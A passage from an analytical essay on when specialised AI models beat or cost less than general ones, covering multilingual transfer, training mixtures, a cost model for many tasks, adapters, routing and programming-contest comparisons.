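*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reversal in models with 2 billion parameters. It compared models trained from scratch on one language with models fine-tuned from one that had already learned many languages. The fine-tuned models were ahead at first, but the models trained from scratch overtook them after between 144 billion and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers had no clear explanation, and a different starting model might move the crossover.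 But 144 billion tokens is equivalent to about 1.4 million books. English and some other major languages have that much text, but very few of the tasks that a business might want to automate do.

### When other tasks get in the way

A model that learns several tasks uses many of the same parameters for all of them. A model that reads both English and German, for example, has to use some of its capacity to work out whether "gift" means a present, as in English, or poison, as in German. A small model may not have enough capacity, and training on one task can then change the shared parameters in ways that make the model worse at another. Researchers call this interference, or negative transfer.

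Longpre and colleagues tested whether training on one language helps a model learn another, in the largest study of its kind so far, with 774 training runs and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained a model on equal amounts of two languages and compared it with a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. If the second language made no difference, the bilingual model would need 84 billion tokens to reach the same level, because only half of them are in the target language. The transfer score is positive if the bilingual model needs fewer than 84 billion tokens and negative if it needs more.

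The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for languages that don't, so at this size interference outweighed transfer on average. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. Close relatives such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped each other, and English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. However, help was often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another had almost no correlation with how much it was helped in return.

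Interference decreases as a model gets bigger. In the scaling law that Longpre and colleagues fitted, a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total to cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them. It needs 32% less text per language because of transfer, and it needs the additional parameters because of interference.

Training computation grows with parameters multiplied by tokens, so the broad model needs 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8, times as much as one narrow model. Training four narrow models would take 4 times as much, so the broad model saves only about 4%, and it uses about 1.4 times as much computation per answer. This result favours specialists more than the success of general chat models might suggest. But the calculation assumes that every language has plenty of fresh text. Without transfer from other languages, a model for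 a language with little text would have to train repeatedly on the same pages, which soon stops helping.

Interference may also partly explain why the set of robot-control models described earlier outperformed a single model. Nobody has measured a full table of transfer scores for ordinary work, such as contracts, diagnoses and invoices, so it's hard to know how far the results for languages apply there.

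When a model learns tasks one after the other, the damage can be much worse. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters only to reduce errors on the new task, without protecting earlier skills, and the loss of those skills is known as catastrophic forgetting. If a law firm fine-tunes a chat model on its contracts, for example, the model may become worse at arithmetic or French. This hardly matters if the model will only ever read contracts, but it is a serious problem for a developer who wants to keep adding skills to one general system. A common remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old training data in with the new.

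### Dividing a training budget

Since both general and task data are useful, a developer with a fixed budget must decide how much of each to use, and when. Grangier and colleagues tested a method for developers who have very little task data. They sorted a large collection of web text into 1,024 clusters of similar documents and counted how often each cluster appeared in the task data. If a cluster makes up 5% of the task data but only 0.1% of the web text, the method samples it 50 times as often as random sampling would. They trained a small model from scratch on this mixture and fine-tuned it on the task.

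With a million tokens of task data, the specialist outperformed the fine-tuned larger model in the table, which has about six times as many parameters. It needed broad data because the task data, equivalent to about ten books, was far too little to learn from alone. But it didn't have to be built on a broad model, or do well on the parts of the web that had little to do with its task.

The drawback is that none of this training can be shared between tasks. At the budgets in the paper, each new task needs up to 130 hours of computation on one chip. Grangier and colleagues propose training a large network that can be converted into any of 32 small ones. It takes up to 650 hours to train once, and then about a minute of fine-tuning per task. A separate specialist needs less computation if there is only one task, but at the largest budgets 50 tasks would take 6,500 hours with separate specialists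 and about 651 with the shared network. The separate specialists would be somewhat more accurate. Grangier and colleagues also tried distillation from the larger model, but it brought little improvement once they counted the computation used to train that model.

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) argue that developers usually introduce task data too late. The usual method is to pre-train a model on general text and then fine-tune it on the subject. Baek and Maini's team also included subject data in pre-training, as 0.1% to 5% of the mixture, before fine-tuning as usual. They tried this with chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs, using 300 million tokens of each. Their main model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens.

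Early mixing let the model match the best result of the usual method with 1.75 times fewer pre-training tokens for music, 1.56 times fewer for proofs and 1.40 times fewer for chemistry. On proofs, the model also beat a larger one, with 3 billion parameters, that had seen the subject only in fine-tuning. On chemistry, it closed only 23% of the gap with the larger model, probably because ordinary web text already contains a fair amount of chemistry. Models trained with early mixing also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning, because they had less left to learn. Replay during fine-tuning improved the usual method, but early mixing still did better.

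Repetition limits this approach. At a 5% share, the model trains on 10 billion tokens from a 300-million-token collection, so it goes through the whole collection about 33 times. The general text around it seems to prevent memorisation up to a point. Baek and colleagues split the error on new examples into the error on the training examples, which keeps falling, and the gap between the two errors, which keeps growing with repetition. The best mixture therefore depends on the length of training. For music, a 10% share was best in runs of under 30 billion tokens, while 2% was best beyond about 240 billion.

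For a collection of only 3 million tokens, even a 0.1% share repeats the data about 67 times over the whole run, and early mixing did more harm than good in long runs. With 30 million tokens, introducing the subject in the last tenth of pre-training worked better. Garfinkel's sonnets would be a far smaller collection than either. For collections that small, the method used by Grangier and colleagues seems more promising, because it uses the task data to choose general text instead of repeating that data.

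These experiments support one claim by Goldfeder and colleagues, that a small model planned for one subject from the beginning can beat a larger one adapted afterwards. But all the models are tiny compared with frontier models, and a threefold or sixfold difference in size is much smaller than the difference a real specialist would have to overcome. Many of the gains are also modest. The error on new text fell by 2.0% for music and 0.8% for chemistry, although accuracy on a set of mathematics questions rose by up to 6 percentage points. DatologyAI, the company behind the study, sells data curation, so it benefits if developers think harder about their training mixtures.

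### What the bitter lesson says about specialists

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes a claim about methods, though people often cite it as a reason to expect general AI to win. It concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into a system, which helps in the short run. But as computation gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, eventually do better.

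One of his examples is computer chess. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Search is a general method, but this machine was a thoroughly specialised system that ran on special hardware.

The lesson does count against the kind of specialist Szabo had in mind, which was efficient because engineers had supplied its knowledge. That advantage lasts only until computation is cheap enough for a machine to learn the same things, and Sutton also thought that the contents of minds are too complex to build in by hand. But a protein model that learns from known structures follows his advice as well as a chat model does, so Goldfeder and colleagues can agree with him without contradicting themselves.

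The lesson may favour generality indirectly, because more computation helps a learner only if it has enough data. When Hernandez and colleagues held a small Python dataset fixed and made the models bigger, the models trained only on Python stopped improving, while those that had started with English continued to get better. If computation keeps getting cheaper and a task's data doesn't grow, a developer can use the additional computation only by bringing in data from elsewhere. This may help explain cases like BloombergGPT, a model trained mainly on financial text that beat GPT-3 on financial tasks. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) recounts how it then lost to the larger and more general GPT-4.

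Specialised systems can avoid this limit when a computer can generate their training data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, learned Go by playing 140 million games against itself, without any English text. The same approach can work wherever a computer can easily check the result, as with formal proofs and some kinds of programming. It's much harder to apply to sonnets, legal advice or nursing, where the examples have to come from people.

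## When is one general model cheaper than many specialised ones?

When people have to supply the training examples, a developer usually needs some general training to make up for the scarce data. A buyer still has to choose which model to run afterwards. A hospital, for example, could keep sending its discharge letters to a general model or pay to adapt one. The better choice depends on how many letters it has and what each option costs per letter. In the cost test developed from Garfinkel's interview, each task had its own costs. Treating all tasks as alike is less realistic but makes it easier to see which costs matter.

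### A cost model for many tasks

Suppose users want N different tasks done, and they call on a system q times for each task. A call is a single request to a model, such as one letter to summarise. The totals depend on five costs:

- F_G is the cost of developing the general model.
- F_S is the cost of developing one specialist from scratch.
- f is the cost of adapting the general model to one task.
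- c_G is the cost of one call to the general model.
- c_S is the cost of one call to a specialist, whether separately trained or derived.

If all the options do the tasks equally well, the general model alone costs

F_G + N × q × c_G

Separately trained specialists cost

N × (F_S + q × c_S)

and derived specialists cost

F_G + N × (f + q × c_S)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that F_G is $1 billion, F_S is $5 million and f is $20,000. Suppose also that there are 1,000 tasks, and that a call costs 1 cent with the general model and 0.1 cents with a specialist.

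| | 100 million calls per task | 1 billion calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| General model alone | $2 billion | $11 billion |
| Separately trained specialists | $5.1 billion | $6 billion |
| Derived specialists | $1.12 billion | $2.02 billion |

The general model costs less than separately trained specialists at the lower volume and more at the higher one. They break even when

q = (N × F_S − F_G) / (N × (c_G − c_S))

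which is about 444 million calls per task. Below that, saving 0.9 cents per call can't make up for an extra $4 billion of development. Derived specialists are the cheapest option in both columns, because they need only one very expensive development project and are still cheap to run.

Sharing F_G across tasks creates what economists call economies of scope, which are savings from producing several things together. For a single task, a $5 million specialist is far cheaper than a billion-dollar general model. But derived specialists become cheaper than separately trained ones once there are more than F_G / (F_S − f) tasks, which here means at least 201, and every task after that saves another $4.98 million. The number of calls doesn't affect this comparison, since both kinds of specialist cost the same to run.

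Most firms don't pay F_G directly, because they rent a general model and pay its developer per call. The developer still has to recover F_G, and recovering $1 billion over 100 billion calls adds a cent to the price of each. For a firm that already rents a general model, a derived specialist pays for itself after f / (c_G − c_S) calls, or about 2.2 million.

Some tasks are more common than others, so a firm may do best with a mixture of general and specialised models. Suppose it has 20 tasks with 100 million calls each and 980 tasks with 50,000 calls each. Renting the general model for everything costs $20.5 million, and using a derived specialist for every task costs $22.0 million. Using derived specialists for the 20 common tasks and renting the general model for the rest costs $2.9 million.

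### What 2026 prices do to the example

F_G and F_S must stay illustrative, but developers publish what they charge for calls. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model on general sale. The prices are $2 and $10 for the mid-range GPT-6 Sol, and 10 and 50 cents for the small GPT-6 Luna. A call with 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, roughly a long letter and a short summary, therefore costs 2 cents with Astra, 0.4 cents with Sol and 0.02 cents with Luna.

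For the specialist, *Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management* (2026) gives $0.20 per million tokens as the price of an open vision model that somebody else hosts. If a small text model costs the same, the call comes to 0.024 cents. With f still at $20,000, the specialist pays for itself after these numbers of calls:

| General model it replaces | Price per call | Calls needed |
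|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 cents | 1.0 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.4 cents | 5.3 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.02 cents | never |

The illustrative figure of 1 cent for c_G was reasonable for a frontier model, but the cheapest general model costs less per call than the hypothetical specialist. A buyer would then need another reason to specialise, such as better quality or keeping data on its own machines. Much of the efficiency that people attribute to specialisation comes from using small models, which can also be general.

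Nearly all of the $20,000 for f would go to the people who collect the training examples, remove the bad ones and test the result, because fine-tuning itself costs little. The fine-tuning service Tinker charges $0.44 per million tokens to train a model with 8 billion parameters (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*). At that price, one pass through 10,000 to 100,000 examples of 1,200 tokens each would cost between $5 and $53.

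At low volumes, a specialised model may save only a trivial amount. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) describes a diagnosis system that uses a small medical model. Running it on 10,000 cases a year costs $72, against $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper calls this difference material, but the saving is at most $56 a year, so an upfront cost of $20,000 would take more than 350 years to recover.

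A firm that buys its own hardware also has to recover that fixed cost. In the transportation paper, owning a chip becomes cheaper than paying for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, at only 8 image queries an hour. For text, owning becomes cheaper than the smaller GPT-4o mini at 617 queries an hour, and cheaper than the hosted price of an open model with 8 billion parameters at 2,684. These figures assume steady demand, and the comparison can change a great deal depending on how busy the chips are.

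### How developers make and serve derived specialists

The cheapest common way to specialise a model is a low-rank adapter, usually called LoRA. Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a large grid of parameters, W. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in the grid. An adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner grids, A and B, so that the output becomes

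xW + xAB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. A firm with 1,000 specialists can therefore store one full model and 1,000 small additions to it.

Adapters also make it easier to serve specialists that few people use. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) explains that a server can calculate xW for a whole batch of requests at once, then add the xAB of each request's own adapter. In *LoRA Land* (2024), a single chip served 25 fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to thousands of users. *S-LoRA* (2023) showed that one machine could serve thousands of adapters, and *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes deployments on that scale as current practice in large companies.

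Adapters have some drawbacks. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) found that adapters of different sizes slow each other down when they share a machine, and that a few are used much more than the rest. Its method of moving adapters between machines needed up to 50% fewer chips, which suggests that simpler arrangements waste many. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that adapters often give worse output than ordinary fine-tuning, although Thinking Machines, the company behind Tinker, says its version can match ordinary fine-tuning.

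An adapter doesn't make the underlying model smaller, so a call to a frontier model with an adapter still costs at least as much as a call to the frontier model alone. This means c_S is low only when the base model is small. Distillation helps by training a small model to imitate a large model's answers. The firm pays the large model's price for those answers, then the small model's price for each call after that.

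A specialist can also incorporate a firm's private knowledge. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), an essay about automated bookkeeping, points out that an invoice almost never shows the buyer's internal supplier code or the account to charge. A specialist can learn these from the buyer's past records, and the essay recommends building the specialist on a general model.

The company could instead put the same information in the prompt, but it would pay for it at every call. Sending GPT-6 Sol 28,000 tokens of background costs 5.6 cents each time, or 0.56 cents if OpenAI has cached the text from an earlier call. Fine-tuning replaces some of that recurring cost with a one-off cost, f, and is most attractive when there is a lot of information and it rarely changes.

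### Nvidia's case for small models

The best-known recent argument for this approach is *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia. It concerns agents, programs that call a language model many times to plan and carry out a job with software tools. In the paper, a model counts as small if it runs fast enough to serve one person on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

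Belcak and colleagues argue that agents use only a narrow part of what a large model can do. A typical call might ask for a command in a fixed format, and a model that also knows French poetry has no advantage there. A small model fine-tuned to produce that one format may even make fewer mistakes. They say that serving a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. They also propose a procedure for converting an existing agent:

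1. Record the calls it makes and the answers it gets.
2. Remove private information, keeping 10,000 to 100,000 examples.
3. Group similar calls together to find tasks that recur.
4. Choose a small model for each task.
5. Fine-tune it on the examples, or distil the large model's answers into it.
6. Repeat as the work changes.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that suitably specialised small models could handle 60%, 40% and 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. If all calls cost the same and a small model costs a twentieth as much, moving 60% of them would reduce spending by 57%. However, the percentages are the researchers' judgements about what the agents do, and no models were replaced to check them.

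Nvidia's commercial interests are mixed. It sells chips for running both large and small models, but it also sells chips for personal computers, develops some of the small models the paper praises, and makes the software the paper credits with making them easier to serve. The paper says its views are not necessarily those of its authors' employers, invites criticism, and answers several objections.

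One objection to small specialised models is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning can close the gap, that small models are cheap enough to run that they can reason for longer, and that agents break hard problems into simple steps anyway. The last point depends on something other than the small models breaking the problem down well, and they accept that this may require a large general model.

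Belcak and colleagues are less confident in answering the objection that large providers can run general models more cheaply because they combine demand from many customers. A specialised model may have few requests to process at a time, and its owner must also pay engineers to keep it running. Belcak and colleagues say the "jury is still out", though they expect better scheduling software and cheaper infrastructure to help. Adapters address part of the problem by letting rarely used specialised models share a machine, but they do little to reduce the cost of engineers.

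### Sending easy calls to small models

A firm doesn't have to choose one model for everything. Routing means sending each call to the cheapest model that can probably handle it. In one version, a small model tries first, and a large model takes over if the answer doesn't seem good enough. If a fraction e of calls moves up to the large model, the average cost is

c_S + e × c_G

With the illustrative prices, sending 20% of calls on to the large model costs an average of 0.3 cents per call, against 1 cent for the large model alone. The method saves money as long as fewer than 90% of calls go on to the large model. But checking the small model's answers adds to the cost, and the check will sometimes accept bad ones.

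In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler version on their own home-automation system. The system makes five kinds of call. Three work out what a user wants and which devices to switch, and the other two plan and write small programs. The kind of call is always known before the call is made, so developers can assign a model to each kind in advance, with no judge.

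They first tested seven small models and two commercial ones on 280 cases. The best small model was statistically indistinguishable from both commercial models on four of the five kinds of call, but clearly worse at writing programs. They then tested the whole system with real requests in one building, and a person judged the results. They excluded three cases in which other software was at fault. In the remaining 43, the system succeeded 39 times when a commercial model handled everything. It also succeeded 39 times when the commercial model only planned and wrote programs, at 28% of the cost. With small models alone, it succeeded 35 times.

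This supports Nvidia's argument on a point that its estimates left open, which is how much money small models would save. Replacing 60% of calls may save very little if the easy calls are also the short ones. In the home-automation system, however, 81% of the spending went on choosing which devices to switch, because the prompt had to list every device in the building. A small model with 12 billion parameters got 95.7% of those cases right.

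But the small models in the test were general models with no fine-tuning for home automation, so the savings came from size and routing, not specialised training. The researchers also counted local calls as free, ignoring the cost of the machine that ran them. Some small models failed badly. One switched on a device in response to 87.2% of requests for devices the building didn't have, and another, when asked to choose devices, took no action on any request.

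Failures like these matter more in long jobs. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, argue that buyers should compare the cost of a completed task instead of the cost of a call. Suppose a job has n steps, each step costs c and succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole attempt. If every attempt runs to the end and failed ones start again, a completed job costs on average

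n × c / pⁿ

Suppose a small model gets 95% of steps right and a large one gets 99% right at ten times the cost per attempt. In a job with 20 steps, the small model needs 2.8 attempts on average and the large one 1.2, so the large model costs about four times as much per completed job. The costs are equal at about 56 steps. In general, the break-even number of steps is the log of the cost ratio divided by the log of the accuracy ratio, which here is ln(10) / ln(0.99 / 0.95).

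In a pilot study, Siraj and Barbati measured the energy 15 open models used on two artificial tasks, and 72 of 88 crossovers happened about where they had predicted. When tasks had 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters used a tenth as much energy per completed task as one with 27 billion. When tasks had 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion used almost four times as much as one with 8 billion. Checking each step and repeating only the failures would help the small model, but many actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

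### Specialisation inside a general model

A mixture-of-experts model uses a similar idea within a single network. It divides parts of the network into experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them, as in the translation models in *GShard*. One of the models in the home-automation test has 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion for each token. It needs enough memory for all 26 billion, but its computation per token is closer to that of a much smaller model.

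Developers don't usually assign subjects to the experts. The router and the experts learn together, and any division of labour develops during training. *DBES* measured how unevenly several models use their experts for different subjects, where zero means that a model uses all its experts equally. For medical questions, a large Qwen model scored 0.99 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31. The Qwen model's sets of experts also differed more from subject to subject than DeepSeek-R1's did. So a mixture-of-experts model may develop something like internal specialists, but it doesn't have to.

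In the cost model, this design lowers c_G without giving up shared development. If it cuts the cost of a general call from 1 cent to 0.2 cents, the break-even point between the general model and separately trained specialists rises from 444 million calls per task to 4 billion. For a firm that rents the general model, a derived specialist pays off at 20 million calls instead of 2.2 million. Specialists can use the same design, but they probably gain less from it because a narrow model has less unused knowledge to skip.

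### Unforeseen tasks and coordination

So far, the model has depended on knowing the N tasks in advance. Garfinkel's reply to the forum post about GPT-3 gave two reasons, besides scarce data, why general systems might be more efficient. The first was uncertainty about which tasks will come up. A general system that can already do many tasks may be cheaper if it is slow or expensive to build new narrow systems, find the right existing one or switch between them.

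Suppose a firm considers specialists for 100 possible tasks but expects only 10 of them to become common. Adapting a model to all 100 costs $2 million, or $200,000 for each one it ends up using. The break-even point for each of those ten rises from 2.2 million calls to 22 million. The firm could instead send everything to a general model at first, then build specialists only for the tasks that recur, as in Nvidia's procedure.

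The second reason was coordination. Garfinkel wrote that three people cooking a meal together spend some of their effort deciding who does what and keeping track of each other's progress. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, made a similar argument about firms. They claimed that the costs of coordinating specialised workers whose tasks depend on each other, among other things, limit specialisation more often than the size of the market, which Adam Smith had emphasised.

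To add this to the model, suppose a job has five steps and four handovers between specialists. The specialists save 0.9 cents per step, or 4.5 cents in total. If each handover costs 1 cent for copying information and checking formats, only half a cent of that saving remains. If handovers also cause a mistake in one job in 100, and fixing it takes $5 of a person's time, the mistakes alone cost 5 cents per job, which is more than the specialists save.

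Easier communication doesn't necessarily lead to finer specialisation, even in theory. *The Demand for Coordination*, a later economic analysis, finds that it often leads to less, because broad jobs and frequent communication work well together. AI may therefore not specialise much more finely than people do, even though computers exchange information far more easily. But the paper's model depends on how much freedom employees have in their work, so it may not apply to software at all.

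The forum post counted ease of use in GPT-3's favour, and part of that advantage is that a general model needs less coordination. Someone who uses many narrow models has to know which one to use and how. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *SLM vs. LLM*, warns that too many small models turn their user into an "integrator" who has to make them work together, which could cancel out the savings. Hasan and colleagues add that a simple interface moves a system's complexity to engineers, data managers and compliance staff, whose salaries don't appear in the price per call. A firm that uses a general model still pays some of those costs, though probably not separately for each task.

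Drexler pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, which he calls Comprehensive AI Services. Garfinkel imagined that a supporter of this view might answer his argument by saying that AI-driven research might eventually become very good at creating specialised systems when someone needs them, and at coordinating them. Garfinkel was unsure whether he found this convincing in the long run.

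The reply is quite strong under the cost model. If automation reduced f from $20,000 to $20, a specialist would pay off after about 2,200 calls, and specialists would make sense for many tasks that are now too rare. The computation for fine-tuning a small model already costs little, so most of the reduction would have to come from automating testing and the collection of examples. But doing that for thousands of different tasks seems to require a fairly general system, one that can work out what an unfamiliar task involves, find suitable data and recognise good results. Cheap specialists could then handle most calls, but they would depend on a general system to create them.

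### Upkeep and obsolescence

A specialist also costs money after it is finished, because suppliers change their invoices, laws change, and users start asking for different things. *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) lists some of the continuing work, including tests with realistic scenarios, checks for bias, and monitoring for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. If this work costs $5,000 a year for each specialist, maintaining 1,000 of them costs $5 million a year, and each needs about 560,000 calls a year just to cover its upkeep.

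Users of a rented general model also have upkeep costs. Benthall and Clark point out that its developer may change or withdraw it, so every application that depends on it needs testing again. They also think good tests can make the general model unnecessary, because once a firm has specified exactly what it wants and can measure whether it is getting it, a much simpler and faster model may do the job. This seems most plausible for stable tasks with clear right answers, such as assigning invoices to accounts.

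The larger risk for a specialised model is that a better or cheaper general model arrives before the specialised one has recovered its costs. BloombergGPT lost its lead on financial tasks to GPT-4, but a fall in the price of general models can make a specialised model uneconomic even if its quality holds up. OpenAI priced GPT-5.6 Luna at 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens from 30 July 2026 (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*), a cut of roughly 80% according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

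A firm that spent $20,000 on a specialised model just before the cut would have expected to recover its money after about 10 million calls, because each call cost 0.024 cents, compared with about 0.22 cents for GPT-5.6 Luna. After the cut, a Luna call cost 0.044 cents, and the firm would need 100 million calls. At current prices, it would lose money on every call by using its own model rather than GPT-6 Luna.

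Obsolescence is much more expensive for specialists trained separately than for those adapted from a general model. If better general models make a specialist obsolete every year, keeping up for five years costs $25 million per task with separate training but only $100,000 with adaptation, plus a share of the cost of developing each new general model. A firm that adapts a general model can also reuse its examples and tests with the next one. A small f may therefore matter more than a low c_S when the future is uncertain.

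### A bet on a thousand narrow networks

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay written for a Future Fund prize competition, predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive fairly soon but be slow and bloated. It offers a bet that "1,000 distinct instances of differentiated narrow networks" would outperform a single general system, given equal training data, computing power and memory, and a real business or military objective. Its reasons include that a general system would take longer to train, need more checks on its behaviour and answer more slowly because its network is larger.

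Requiring equal resources makes the bet harder for the narrow side than it seems. In the illustration, the general model costs $1 billion to develop. Splitting that sum among 1,000 separately trained networks gives each $1 million, a fifth of what a good specialist needs. If the budget also covers use, at 100 million calls per task, $2 billion pays for the general model to do all 1,000 tasks but for only 392 separately trained specialists. At a billion calls per task, the narrow side wins, because 1,000 specialists cost $6 billion and the general model costs $11 billion.

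The narrow side would win at both volumes if it could use specialists derived from a general model. But it would have to build or rent that model first, and according to the essay, people will never bother with general AI once they have proved they can make it. Comparing 1,000 networks with a single instance also favours the narrow side. With the same memory and computing power, the general system's owner can run as many copies as will fit. When demand for one task rises suddenly, all those copies can work on it, while most of the 1,000 narrow networks are idle.

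A real business or military objective also tends to include tasks that nobody listed beforehand, and the results of one task usually affect the next. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, which proposes something close to the thousand networks, tries to deal with this by putting a small general-purpose model in charge. To evaluate a new drug, for example, that model would divide the question between legal and biochemistry specialists, which would then reconcile their findings. Running only the specialists each question needs could use much less energy than running a large general model. But the model in charge has to understand questions from every field well enough to divide them correctly, and if it misses part of the problem, the specialists can't make up for it.

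## Which performs better when the two are tested on the same task?

General and specialised systems often differ in how well they do the same task, which the break-even calculations did not account for. Researchers have run many tests to see which does better, but the results seem to conflict, partly because few of the tests compare like with like.

### What a fair test has to hold equal

Comparisons between specialised and general-purpose AI systems can be badly misleading when the systems are tested on different benchmarks. One example is penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) lists reported success rates of 60% to 96% for specialised systems and 15% to 24% for general-purpose ones. But developers usually tested the specialised systems on benchmarks designed around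 their own attack scenarios, while the general-purpose figures come from a shared benchmark called AutoPenBench. On purpose-built benchmarks, general-purpose systems succeeded 74% to 92% of the time, so the choice of benchmark made far more difference than the kind of system.

Besides using the same questions, a fair test should hold four things equal:

- Both systems should have access to the same task data, which a general model can use as worked examples or reference documents. Neither should have trained on the test questions.
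- Both should have had similar amounts of training computation, because otherwise the bigger budget may explain the result.
- Each answer should cost about the same. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 97% of the time, so extra attempts can easily look like extra skill.
- Both should date from about the same time, because general models improve quickly.

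Hardly any test meets all four conditions, and how much that matters depends on what the comparison is for. The best way to find out whether specialising helps is to compare a specialist with the general model its developers started from. A hospital that needs a system this month wants the best quality for the price among the models on sale, regardless of what each developer spent on training. A specialist can beat its parent model and still lose to a newer general model that costs the same.

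### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) makes both kinds of comparison. The general model is o1, which reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI then turned o1 into a specialist, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each.

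They gave o1-ioi more reinforcement learning on programming problems, then built a procedure around it by hand:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write random test inputs, and group the programs that give the same outputs.
3. Score each group, using the contest's public tests, the model's own tests and a learned scoring function.
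4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit that human contestants faced, starting with the hardest subtasks.

In simulated CodeForces contests, where ratings work much like chess ratings, o1 reached 1673 and the complete o1-ioi system reached 2214. Under the usual rating formula, a 541-point lead means winning about 96% of the time. The extra training added only 134 of those points. A simple filter that rejected programs that failed the public tests added 285, and the rest of the procedure added 122. The comparison is fair on date and parent model, but o1-ioi used far more computation per problem, and most of its gain came from choosing well among many attempts.

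OpenAI then tested o3, a later general model, without the hand-built procedure. It reached a CodeForces rating of 2724, 510 points above the specialist. o1-ioi had scored 213 points in the live IOI contest. A later version of o3 scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. It generated only 1,024 programs per problem, and the researchers submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation.

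During training, o3 learned part of the procedure that engineers had designed for o1-ioi. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program and checked that both gave the same outputs.

This comparison wasn't equal, because OpenAI gave o3 much more training computation, and the version that attempted the IOI problems also had newer training data. A specialist made from o3 with the same care might well have beaten o3. But the hand-built advantage didn't last long, as the olympiad took place in September 2024 and OpenAI published the o3 results in February 2025.

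Researchers soon returned to specialised procedures, now using better models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached the gold-medal standard on the IOI 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose parameters anyone can download. Their procedure, similar in outline to the one for o1-ioi, generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted from each in turn.

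The next year, the same team at Nvidia (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a general model on worked solutions to contest problems, as described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. The model has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for each token. For each problem, the system generated 200 programs, submitted ten that differed from each other, and used their scores to try again, for up to five rounds. It scored 535.4 points out of 600 at IOI 2026, where the best human contestant scored 498.27.

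The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and the system ran on up to 760 Nvidia chips at once. The team had also adapted the system for this contest. In five later runs without those adaptations, it averaged 521.72, ranging from 495.0 to 545.8, so the adaptations may have made no difference.

Beating people doesn't show that a specialist beats general models. Ficek and colleagues also compared single answers on the IOI 2025 problems, all run through the same testing software:

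| Model | Kind | Active parameters | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | General | not given | 66.0% |
| Large specialist, taught by GLM-5.2 | Derived specialist | 55 billion | 59.4% |
| The large specialist's parent | General | 55 billion | 45.5% |
| Small specialist | Derived specialist | 3 billion | 48.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | General | 3 billion | 40.8% |
| The small specialist's parent | General | 3 billion | 21.7% |

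Both specialists beat their parent models, and the smaller specialist more than doubled its parent's score. It also beat a general model with the same number of active parameters and scored slightly higher than one with 18 times as many, though it fell just short of that larger model on two other sets of contest problems. This is about the best evidence available that a derived specialist can do the same work with much less computation.

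But the large specialist scored lower than GLM-5.2, the general model that wrote its worked solutions, although their answers were about equally long. Ficek and colleagues report results with five rounds of feedback only for their own two models, so the contest score doesn't show how GLM-5.2 would have done with the same feedback. They also compared their specialists only with open models, not the strongest closed ones.

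### Olympiad mathematics

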